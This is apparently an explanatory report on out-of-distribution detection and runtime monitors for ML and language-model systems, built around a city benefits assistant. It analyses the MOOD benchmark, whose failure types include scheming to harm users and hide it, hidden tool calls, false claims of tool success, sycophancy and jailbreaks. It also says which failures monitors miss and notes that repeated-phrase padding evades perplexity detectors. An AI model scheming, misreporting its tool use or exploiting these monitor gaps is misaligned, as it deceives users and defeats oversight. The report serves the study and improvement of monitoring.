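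Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of where every image came from, and tested it on 54 combinations of image set and network. In the 18 combinations where the foreign images belonged to classes the network had never learned, the detector's median recall for the network's errors was below 93%. The errors it missed were on familiar images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by design. Recall was even lower in the combinations with altered images or images deliberately changed to fool the network, and there the detector also rejected many correct answers.

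The city's figures are a stronger example of this. Suppose a detector flags every Spanish conversation and nothing else. Spanish makes up 15% of the traffic, so the detector flags 1,500 conversations a day, of which 450 contain a wrong answer. It misses another 680 wrong answers, which are in English. Although it detects Spanish perfectly, its recall for wrong answers is 40% and its precision is 30%.

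The main objection to the performance boundary is that nobody can observe it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call the definition "purely theoretical" because it requires the right answer to every possible input. Three of them also wrote the 2022 paper, which partly answers this objection by noting that researchers have the right answers for labelled test data, so they can at least judge monitors by the errors they catch. That is a good way to compare monitors, but it doesn't show whether the best one will work on inputs unlike the labelled ones.

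Dario and colleagues now recommend three monitors in a row. One checks the written conditions, one checks whether the image looks like the training images, and one looks for signs of error inside the model. They tested the combination on a program that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The program made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 images. Together the monitors caught 48% of the mistakes, but they also rejected 31% of all images when the program was right.

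This is weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that the three monitors complement each other. The monitors rejected about 41% of the images in all, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the mistakes. The written-conditions check alone caught 23% of the mistakes by rejecting 21% of the images, which is close to chance. The error detector did best on these images, catching 20% of the mistakes while rejecting 11% of the images.

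On damaged images the order reversed, and the monitor for unfamiliar images did better than the error detector. With heavy noise added, the program failed on 82% of images. The monitor rejected every image, which is crude but was correct for that 82%. The error detector caught only 6% of the mistakes and rejected nearly half of the images that the program had read correctly. It may have failed because it examines the runways that the program finds, and the program often finds none in heavy noise.

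The best reply to Guérin and colleagues is that an error detector is itself a tested system with its own boundary, and its results on familiar inputs are a poor guide to how it does on unfamiliar ones. Some evidence from language models supports this too. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that out-of-distribution detectors catch failures that guard models miss, and that combining the two works better than using a larger guard model alone. The city should judge any monitor by the wrong answers it catches, but it still needs some measure of how unfamiliar an input is to know when to distrust the monitor.

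### Writing the conditions down

Engineers of automated vehicles write down the conditions in which a system is designed to work and call them its *operational design domain* (ODD). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adapted the idea for AI in aircraft. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), the standard for vehicles distinguishes the ODD from the conditions a system may meet in use, which nobody can specify completely. Designers must also make sure that the system operates only inside its ODD and switches off elsewhere.

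An ODD is mostly a list of measurable quantities with permitted ranges. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts these quantities into three groups: conditions outside the aircraft, such as wind and temperature; operating conditions, such as altitude; and the health of the aircraft's parts. For the runway program, Dario and colleagues set six ranges for the aircraft's position and angle, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. They also required a marked and fully visible runway, clear daylight and good weather. Position sensors could supply the six numbers during a flight. Their image collection did not record weather or lighting, so their monitor did not check those conditions.

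Tests can set the limits of the domain by showing where performance drops. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, describe a program that inspects welds at a Renault plant. A study with Renault's staff identified brightness and blur as the conditions that affected the program most. The engineers then altered images step by step and put the brightness limit where the program's performance dropped sharply. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, the monitor detected degraded images with a recall of 90% to 100% and a precision of 68% to 79%, but these figures don't measure whether it caught wrongly judged welds.

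A list can also leave out a condition that matters. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off system specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. They call data "novelty" when they satisfy every listed condition but would fall outside the domain if the list had one more entry. The new earnings rule produces this kind of data because the city's list includes language and topic but not the date of the law.

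Such gaps are common, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, explain, because experts can often state single ranges but not how they interact. How tightly a car can turn, for instance, depends on its speed. They derive the boundary from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded point gets a membership value of 1 that fades with distance, and the values combine as

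$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two nearby points contribute 0.5 and 0.4, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A condition counts as inside the tested domain when the total reaches a threshold, which the engineers set using records they had held back.

The method needs numerical conditions, so it is hard to apply to text. Only some of the city's conditions are easy to check.

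| Condition | Permitted | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Language-identification software |
| Medium | Typed text | Type of file |
| System | The tested model and instructions | Version record |
| Law | The rules behind the reference answers | Date of the last legal review |
| Topic | Either benefit | A classifier, or stored examples |
| Task | Explaining a rule or working out an amount | A classifier |

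No sensor can measure the topic of a conversation, so a classifier has to identify it, and the classifier makes mistakes of its own. A resident may ask about rent and, in the same sentence, whether her landlord can evict her, so only half of her question is inside the boundary. Another may start by asking about unemployment benefit and be discussing his divorce ten messages later.

In *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey of the filters around language models, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) observe that it is often hard to establish what a filter should require. They describe NVIDIA's NeMo, a tool that comes close to an ODD for text. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar request among those that developers have stored. The boundary is in effect a list of examples. Every message has a nearest example,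 however, including the one about a parking fine, so someone still has to decide how similar a message must be to count as inside the domain.

A written boundary is still useful to the city. The first four checks in the table take little effort to run, and they would detect the Spanish questions, the photographed letters, a swapped model and, if someone keeps the date current, the new law.

### Limits set by difficulty

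The performance boundary becomes usable if staff replace "is correct" with "is correct often enough". The inside is then every request whose estimated chance of a correct answer is at least some threshold $\tau$:

$$S_\tau = \{x : \hat{P}(\text{correct} \mid x) \ge \tau\}$$

ADeLe rates the demands of each request from its text, and these ratings can supply the estimate. Suppose the city sets $\tau$ at 85% and sorts its first 2,000 test questions by how much quantitative reasoning they need.

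| Level | Questions | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,200 | 1,152 | 96% |
| 2 | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 3 | 190 | 140 | 74% |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The limit belongs at level 2. Level 3 is outside because the assistant does badly there, and the city has enough questions to be sure of it. Level 4 is outside because the city has too few questions to judge it. The assistant got eight out of ten right, so its true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Staff should record which reason applies, since level 3 needs a better assistant or a human caseworker, while level 4 needs more test questions first.

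One difficulty scale is not enough, because a question with easy arithmetic may depend on an obscure rule. An assessor trained on the ratings from all the scales can give a single estimate for each request. These estimates hold only under the test conditions, because the ratings do not reflect a question's language or changes in the law. The difficulty limit must therefore apply only within the written boundary, which covers both.

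### Comparing the tests with real use

Staff based the conditions and the test questions on what they imagined residents would ask. To learn what residents actually ask, they need an overview of the real conversations, and nobody can read 10,000 of them a day.

Anthropic built Clio for this purpose (Tamkin et al., 2024). A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation without personal details and records features such as its language. Clio then groups summaries with similar embeddings, and a language model names each group from a sample of its members and arranges the groups into broader ones. Clio drops groups with too few people in them so that nobody can identify an individual, but this also hides rare uses, which are often the untested ones. On nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy.

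Usage differs greatly between products. Anthropic's first economic study, in early 2025, classed about 37% of conversations with Claude as computing and mathematical work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) put programming at 4.2% of messages. The two studies used different categories and covered different customers, and both are now old. Still, a test set that suited one product would have suited the other badly, and neither breakdown would be much use to a benefits office.

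In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used surveys and usage records to identify six common uses of language models: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. They found significant gaps in how well existing benchmarks covered these uses. A buyer who picks a model by its benchmark scores may therefore have little evidence of how well it will do the work staff use it for most.

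The city can measure its own gap. If $u_c$ is the share of real conversations in group $c$, $n_c$ the number of test questions in that group, and $m$ the smallest number that staff regard as evidence, then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_c u_c\,[\,n_c \ge m\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a week of conversations gives this map.

| Group | Share of use | Test questions |
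|---|---|---|
| Rent and housing costs | 40% | 600 |
| Part-time earnings | 20% | 500 |
| Other questions in English | 15% | 860 |
| Questions in Spanish | 15% | 0 |
| Appeals | 8% | 40 |
| Photographed letters | 2% | 0 |

Coverage is 83% if a single question counts as evidence, but drops to 75% if staff require at least 50, because appeals no longer count. How the questions are grouped matters as much as the threshold. If the program writes all its summaries in English, a Spanish question about rent is put in the same group as an English one, the Spanish row disappears, and coverage appears to rise. Staff should therefore split the groups by language and medium before calculating coverage.

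It also helps to check whether the existing data matches the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 existing training images against their landing conditions, only 64% met them. The city has 860 questions for the miscellaneous English topics, which are 15% of use, and 40 for appeals. Moving some of that effort to appeals, where mistakes harm residents most, would improve the evidence more than adding questions to the largest group.

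## Scoring single inputs for unfamiliarity

A resident asks the benefits assistant, in typed English, how to contest a parking fine. The message passes the checks on language, file type and model version, so the city can find out that it is unfamiliar only by comparing it with the questions that staff tested. Nearly every OOD detector makes such a comparison in the same way. It computes a score $s(x)$ for the input $x$ and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

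$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \lambda$$

To set the threshold, the city could build its reference from 1,500 of its 2,000 English questions, score the other 500, and use the 25th-highest score. The detector would then flag about 5% of familiar questions. About 8,300 of the 10,000 daily conversations are in typed English, so there would be about 415 false alarms a day if residents wrote like staff. Residents probably write more hastily, which would raise the number. A 1% rate would produce fewer false alarms, but the threshold would then depend on only five of the 500 questions.

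The city can set this threshold without any examples of unfamiliar messages, which makes the scheme attractive but leaves the detector's recall unknown. To measure recall, researchers take a second collection of text, treat all of it as unfamiliar, and mix it with the familiar text. AUROC here is the chance that an unfamiliar input outscores a familiar one, so a value below 0.5 means that the detector usually gives the familiar input the higher score. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a figure that matters more in deployment: the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Papers usually call this FPR95, but some use nearly the same name for the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

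The detector can use a different model from the assistant. Suppliers of hosted models often withhold the internal numbers required to compute these scores, so the city would probably run a small open model alongside the assistant.

### Perplexity and the likelihood ratio

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. *Perplexity* combines these probabilities over a message of $T$ tokens:

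$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If the four tokens of a message have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is $1000^{1/4}$, or 5.6. On average, the model's uncertainty about each token equaled that of a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens. A message with high perplexity counts as unfamiliar. Without dividing by $T$, any long message would look unfamiliar, because the total probability shrinks with every token.

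Some text is hard to predict wherever it appears, such as a postcode or a surname. The *likelihood ratio* corrects for this by using two versions of one model. The base model $p_{\text{base}}$ has learned from general text, and engineers have fine-tuned the other, $p_{\text{tuned}}$, which means that they trained it further on the reference data:

$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

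In an invented example, a long question about rent has a probability of $10^{-40}$ under the base model and $10^{-32}$ under a model tuned on benefits questions. A short request for a poem has probabilities of $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-17}$. Under the tuned model alone, the poem request looks far more familiar because it is shorter. Dividing the base model's probability by the tuned model's gives $10^{-8}$ for the rent question and 100 for the poem request, which correctly marks the poem request as less familiar. Li and colleagues found that plain probability lacks an assumption about foreign inputs. The base model supplies the assumption that they look like ordinary human writing.

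### Distance from the reference data

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the reference data inside a model. As a language model reads a message, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can serve as an embedding of the message. Let $h$ be this list for a new message, $\mu$ the average list over the reference messages, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The (squared) *Mahalanobis distance* is

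$$D(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

An example with two numbers shows the effect of $\Sigma$. Suppose the reference data have an average of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The point (3, 0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the average but scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9, because the reference data often vary by 3 in the first direction and hardly ever by 1.5 in the second. If the data follow a bell curve in both directions, about 32% of familiar points score above 2.25 and only about 1% score above 9. A threshold of 6.0 would flag 5% of familiar points, so the detector would flag the nearer point and accept the farther one.

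Real embeddings often have thousands of numbers. With 4,096 of them, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the city's 2,000 questions are too few to estimate them. The estimated matrix wouldn't have an inverse, so engineers would first have to shorten the embeddings or simplify the matrix.

A single average also fits badly if the reference data form several clusters, a weakness that *Rainproof* (2022) demonstrates in translation models. Suppose housing questions cluster around −3 on some scale and unemployment questions around 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is 0 and the overall variance is 9.25. A typical housing question scores 9/9.25, or about 1, whereas a message at 0, which resembles neither group, scores 0, the most familiar score possible.

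Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, subtract a second distance, measured from a large body of general text:

$$D_{\text{rel}}(h) = D(h) - D_{\text{general}}(h)$$

A positive score means that the message is closer to general text than to the reference data. As with the likelihood ratio, the correction can give a very unfamiliar message a low score. For example, a garbled message at a distance of 900 from the reference data and 895 from general text scores only 5, while a fluent request for a poem, at distances of 60 and 20, scores 40.

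*Nearest-neighbour* detectors avoid averages altogether. They store the embedding $z_i$ of every reference message and measure the distance from the new embedding $z$ to the $k$-th closest one:

$$s_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

With 2,000 stored questions, the message at 0 is roughly 1.5 from its closest neighbours, while a typical question has neighbours very close to it. Measuring the distance to, say, the fifth-closest neighbour instead of the closest prevents one odd stored question from making everything near it look familiar. Some detectors instead use the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

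### Classifier confidence

The oldest of these scores comes from systems that sort inputs into $K$ known classes. It uses the probability of the most likely class,

$$c(x) = \max_{k} p(y=k \mid x)$$

and treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. A classifier that sorts messages into housing, unemployment and appeals has to divide 100% among the three even for a parking fine, so it may be confidently wrong, like the cat-and-dog classifier shown an aeroplane.

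The *energy score* is meant to recover information lost in this division. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score $f_k$. Raw scores of (5, 1, 1) and of (−1, −5, −5) both produce a top probability of 96%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The quantity $\ln \sum_k e^{f_k}$ is 5.0 in the first case and −1.0 in the second, which suggests that the second input matched no class well.

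A deployer could also ask a language model whether a message is unfamiliar. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) reported that researchers had not yet widely adopted this approach for OOD detection. It would probably work for parking fines if the prompt listed the permitted topics, but the model would then be checking the message against the city's written conditions rather than the test data.

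### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Which score works better depends on what has changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes changes of style or setting, which leave the classifier's task unchanged, from changes of meaning, such as a news topic for which the classifier has no label. It compares the perplexity of GPT-2 with the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier, both small early language models, on 14 pairs of English text collections. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs that differed in style or setting, and confidence did better on both pairs that differed in meaning. The table gives four of the pairs.

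| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 points |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | No correct label available |

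Perplexity can show clearly that inputs are unfamiliar, but not whether a classifier is less accurate on them. It separated Yelp's reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp's. A deployer who switched the classifier off because of that result would have shut down a working system. Perplexity separated RTE's sentence pairs from SNLI's almost as clearly, and there the SNLI classifier's accuracy fell by more than 22 points.

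Arora and colleagues also tested examples that other researchers had designed to fool classifiers. One set added "and true is true" five times to ordinary sentences, and perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.196 because repetition is easy to predict. If 20 tokens have a perplexity of 20, adding 20 more that the model predicts with 90% confidence lowers the overall perplexity to 4.7. On sentence pairs that differed mainly by an antonym, the AUROC was 0.045, so the detector was wrong in more than 95% of comparisons. Padding an unusual request with repeated phrases can therefore get it past such a detector.

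### Unfamiliar text and poor output

Ren and colleagues moved from classifiers to models that generate text. They trained a model to summarise BBC articles, then tested it on CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories and chat transcripts. For some CNN articles, it produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means that the model's summaries of them tended to score as more familiar than its summaries of BBC articles. The relative Mahalanobis distance, computed on the summaries, had an AUROC of 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.998 on the Reddit stories.

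People also rated 100 summaries from each of four collections. Agreement between each score and the ratings was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Within the BBC articles, perplexity had a τ of 0.256 and the relative distance only 0.053. Across all four collections, the distance reached 0.385 and perplexity 0.300. The distance therefore helps show that chat transcripts get worse summaries than BBC articles, but it barely helps predict which BBC articles will get bad ones. Combining the two scores raised τ to 0.422. The benefits office could also use both, since most of its wrong answers are to ordinary English questions, where the distance alone would probably help little.

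In the translation experiment, every method failed to flag legal texts, and the relative distance had an AUROC below 0.4. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, a larger share than for any other collection. But the legal translations were among the best, so missing these texts did no harm.

### Larger models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. When the familiar text was film reviews or newsgroup posts, cosine and Mahalanobis distances distinguished it from other collections almost perfectly without fine-tuning, with AUROCs of at least 0.99 at every model size.

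They also ran a harder test on requests to a banking assistant, in which only half of the *intents* (what customers want done) were familiar. Cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.891 with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar requests, the smallest model missed 59% of the unfamiliar ones and the largest missed 20%. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar intents cut its misses to 15%. The fine-tuned model still mistook "what is the balance on my bills" for a question about a bank balance.

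Cosine distance also needed little data. With a single example per class, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B reached 0.991 on the newsgroup posts, while Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance because variance can't be estimated from one example. Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to how spread out LLaMA's embeddings are. The average cosine similarity between two sentences was about 0.5 in LLaMA, compared with 0.999 in RoBERTa, where sentence embeddings point in nearly the same direction and the angles between them are therefore less informative. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits to save memory lowered the AUROC for film reviews from 0.990 to 0.960, so a deployer who compresses the model should set the threshold again.

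Fine-tuning doesn't always help. Lang and colleagues cite a study in which untuned models did better than tuned ones when the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from different collections. The likely explanation is in the title of *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023). A model tuned to separate banking intents may lose features it doesn't need for that task, including those that would reveal a change of style.

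### What newer work adds

The likelihood ratio had looked weak with GPT-2. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested it with Llama 2 and Mistral models. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text and film reviews as the unfamiliar, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. The tuned Llama model's plain probability had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that it almost always rated a review as more familiar than a post, because the reviews were much shorter. On a collection with 150 familiar intents, the ratio reached 0.917, while a Mahalanobis detector that used the intent labels reached 0.982.

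The ratio's performance at detecting spam depends heavily on the assumption about foreign text. On emails from the company Enron, the ratio detected spam with an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.721 for plain probability. On text messages, plain probability did better, with 0.960 against 0.866 for the ratio. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages don't look like the ordinary writing that the base model represents. Tuning the base model on examples of spam raised the ratio's AUROC to 1.000.

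The ratio worked worst on short questions, because each token adds only a little evidence. Zhang and colleagues took a model tuned for mathematics and tried to detect general yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130. They then had the model answer the questions. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, it calculated a percentage of states. The ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.751. For a model tuned on law, however, that ratio scored 0.131 on the same questions, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.888. A deployer would have to test several versions of the ratio on questions known to be unfamiliar to find the right one.

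A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, warns that even very large models remain limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong about rare cases. It still cites the 2023 LLaMA experiments on language models' own ability to detect unfamiliar text. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may have better embeddings, but the old ones already separated whole collections almost perfectly.

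### Why near-perfect scores say little about open-ended use

Two collections of text usually differ in many ways at once. Film reviews and newsgroup posts, for example, differ in length, layout and vocabulary as well as subject. Arora and colleagues trained a simple program to tell the two sides of each style pair apart by word counts, and its AUROC was at least 0.967 on every pair. The program had seen examples of the unfamiliar text, which a real detector would not have, but its success suggests that these tests don't require much understanding.

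Intent tests are closer to real use, but they come from systems with a fixed list of actions. If a banking program can only make transfers and report balances, flagging a request for a new card is always right. A language model has no such list and might correctly answer an unfamiliar request, such as how to contest a parking fine, so an unfamiliar intent is much weaker evidence of a coming mistake. For this reason, the MOOD benchmark, published in 2026, tests detectors against failures instead of topics.

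An open-ended assistant also has no narrow body of familiar text. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about language models in general, arguing that they have too many abilities for measurements built around one task. Its experiments instead changed the style of the test sentences, for example into Shakespearean English. The benefits office has an easier task because its reference data cover only two benefits. A company that sells a general chatbot would need something like all its past conversations as reference data, and hardly any topic would be unfamiliar compared with those.

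Experiments also often include a large share of unfamiliar text, whereas in real traffic the share may be 1%. At that rate, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 conversations. Its precision would be 16%, even though its AUROC would look excellent.

### Long messages and new languages

Residents often paste a whole letter and add a question at the end. If 950 tokens of a message are ordinary text about rent and 50 are a question about whether the landlord can evict the writer, averaging the activations produces a shift only one-twentieth as large as the eviction question alone would cause. Mahalanobis distance squares the shift, so a score of 100 for the question alone can shrink to 0.25. Arora and colleagues saw a related effect when they added unrelated text to film reviews. Perplexity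 detected long additions better than short ones.

The city could score each passage separately and keep the highest score. That would catch the eviction question, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm. If passages were independent and each had a 1% false positive rate, 18% of ordinary messages with 20 passages would be flagged. The city therefore has to set the threshold using the highest passage score from each familiar message. Conversations pose the opposite problem, because a message such as "And for my brother?" can't be understood without the earlier ones. Lang and colleagues advise using the earlier turns as well.

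A detector is likely to flag a new language even when the assistant handles it well. None of the experiments above tests a harmless change of language, but the Yelp result shows the same mistake with a change of subject. Suppose a new model answers 92% of Spanish questions correctly, the same share as in English. A detector built on the English questions would flag all 1,500 Spanish conversations a day, and only 120 of them would contain a wrong answer. Flagged conversations would then be no more likely to contain a mistake than unflagged ones. Once staff have tested the 400 Spanish questions, they should add them to the reference data so that the detector stops flagging the kinds of conversation the city has already tested.

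### What nobody can learn from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any detection method can come with a guarantee. They used the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a task is learnable if some method, given enough examples, very probably comes close to the best possible result for every kind of data the task allows. They found a condition that out-of-distribution detection must meet to be learnable, and proved that it is not learnable in several scenarios.

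In this setting, a program learns only from familiar data and may then meet classes it has never seen. An invented example shows why it can be impossible to learn the best detector this way. Each message is a point on a line, with 90% of familiar messages between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2. In one city, half of all messages are foreign, and these also lie between 1 and 2. The best detector flags everything in that range and is wrong about 5% of the time. In another city, the foreign messages lie between 5 and 6, and the best detector flags only those and is never wrong. The familiar data is identical in both cities, so any method that learns from that data alone, however much of it there is, must treat messages between 1 and 2 the same way in both. If it flags them, it makes needless mistakes in the second city, and if it accepts them, it misses every foreign message in the first.

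The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possibility, but a detector could still be useful for one city. Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several negative results become positive under *non-uniform* learnability, in which the number of examples needed may differ from one problem to the next. Enough data would solve the problem in those cases, but no single number of examples is enough for all of them, so the city couldn't be sure that its 2,000 questions were enough.

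The city can avoid part of this difficulty by collecting examples from outside the tested domain. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the BBC articles from general web text. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the relative distance. The city could train a similar classifier using the questions residents have already sent about parking fines, evictions and taxes. Lang and colleagues warn that a small set of such examples biases the detector towards the kinds of input in the set. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise questions about parking fines may still accept the first question about a school place.

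## Recognising unfamiliar failures in what the model does

A resident asks the benefits assistant how long she has to appeal. Staff tested 40 questions about appeals, so a detector that scores her message rates it as familiar. But the assistant's search tool returns an error, and the assistant replies that it has checked the city's website and that she has 60 days, when she has only 30. No test question involved a broken search tool, so nobody has seen this kind of answer, and a monitor that checks only the questions will miss it.

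The usual monitor for answers is a guard model, which is trained on conversations that people have labelled safe or unsafe under some policy. These policies differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistencies across public test sets and across guard models, so the Qwen3Guard models have a third label, "controversial". A guard model trained without examples of false claims about a search may well label the resident's conversation safe.

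### Failures held back on purpose

Commercial guard models are hard to test on new kinds of failure, because their developers have trained them on vast safety datasets that may already include those failures. The MOOD benchmark ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution", May 2026) avoids this problem by training its own monitors on a restricted set of conversations, then testing them on seven kinds of failure that the set leaves out. In MOOD, out of distribution (OOD) means unlike that training set.

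To check the separation, the developers gave a judge model a description of each kind of failure. It flagged the described behaviour in at least 92.8% of each test set, but in no more than 7.8% of the guard model's training data. The developers attributed most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. The new failures overlap with the training conversations in length and reading level, so a monitor can't easily use those features to spot them.

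The guard model is a pretrained language model that the developers fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a whole conversation is unsafe. Two OOD detectors score the same conversation. One uses perplexity, from a model fine-tuned on safe conversations, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance between the conversation and safe ones in the guard model's activations. Both score the reply along with the question, so they can react to an odd reply to an ordinary question. The combined score is

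$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw scores are much smaller, so the weight $\lambda$ has to bring the two onto a similar scale. With an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.05, a conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 4.0. Another with a guard score of −0.5 and a distance of 100 gets 4.5, so it ranks as more suspicious despite its lower guard score. The developers chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of failure, and used no unfamiliar ones to set it.

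The threshold allows a 1% false positive rate on safe conversations of the familiar kind. The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard model | Guard model with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | Gives harmful answers like those in the training data | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into self-damaging behaviour | 82.7% | 89.7% |
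| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user lavishly | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by a code or a story | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | Plans in its reasoning to harm the user and hide it | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool for its own purpose without telling the user | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | Claims success with a tool that failed or doesn't exist | 0.6% | 0.7% |
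| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The guard model catches nine in ten familiar failures and almost none of the last three kinds. The benefits assistant's false claim about its search falls into the missing-tools category. In one example from that set, a music tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. So the city shouldn't expect either monitor to flag such answers. A much simpler program could check every claim of a search against the tool's log, but somebody has to think of this failure before writing the program.

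The detectors miss these cases for different reasons. A sycophantic reply contains many improbable words, which raise its perplexity, but a false claim about a tool contains very few. The guard model's activations for familiar conversations lie along a line from safe to unsafe, and the Mahalanobis distance helped most with failures whose activations lay far from that line. Used without perplexity, it raised recall on hidden tool calls to only 8.5%, three times the guard model's figure.

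The distance also worked well only with the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation. That version averaged 44.8%, while the five alternatives averaged 39% to 41%, little better than the guard model alone. The developers compared these versions on the same test sets they used for the main results. If they chose this version because it scored best there, its score is somewhat inflated.

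### How large the gain is

MOOD's abstract reports a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%, while the main text reports a gain of 7 percentage points. Both seem to describe the rise from 38.8% to 45.7% from adding both detectors to the guard model. The abstract's 45% may come from an appendix table, which gives 44.8% for the same combination at the same false positive rate.

More seriously, these averages include the familiar failures. Across only the seven unfamiliar kinds in the table, the average rises from 31% to 39%. That gain is slightly larger than the published one, but the combined monitor still misses about six in ten unfamiliar failures.

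The gain also depends on the threshold and the model. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the published average rises only from 33.7% to 35.5%, and at 2% it rises from 44.1% to 50.2%. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, adding both detectors raises it from 40.4% to 40.8%. The developers suspect they trained this version badly, because they used the same settings for every size.

They also report that OOD detection adds more recall than a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This is narrowly true of the Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.7% with both detectors, and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 36.0% without them. But the smallest Gemma model averaged 34.8% with both detectors, and the largest averaged 40.4% without them. These results don't justify replacing a larger guard model with a small one and detectors if the deployer can run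 the larger one. Adding more guard models of the same kind didn't help. A group of five averaged 37.1%, less than one alone, because their scores were highly correlated.

### Harmless but unfamiliar

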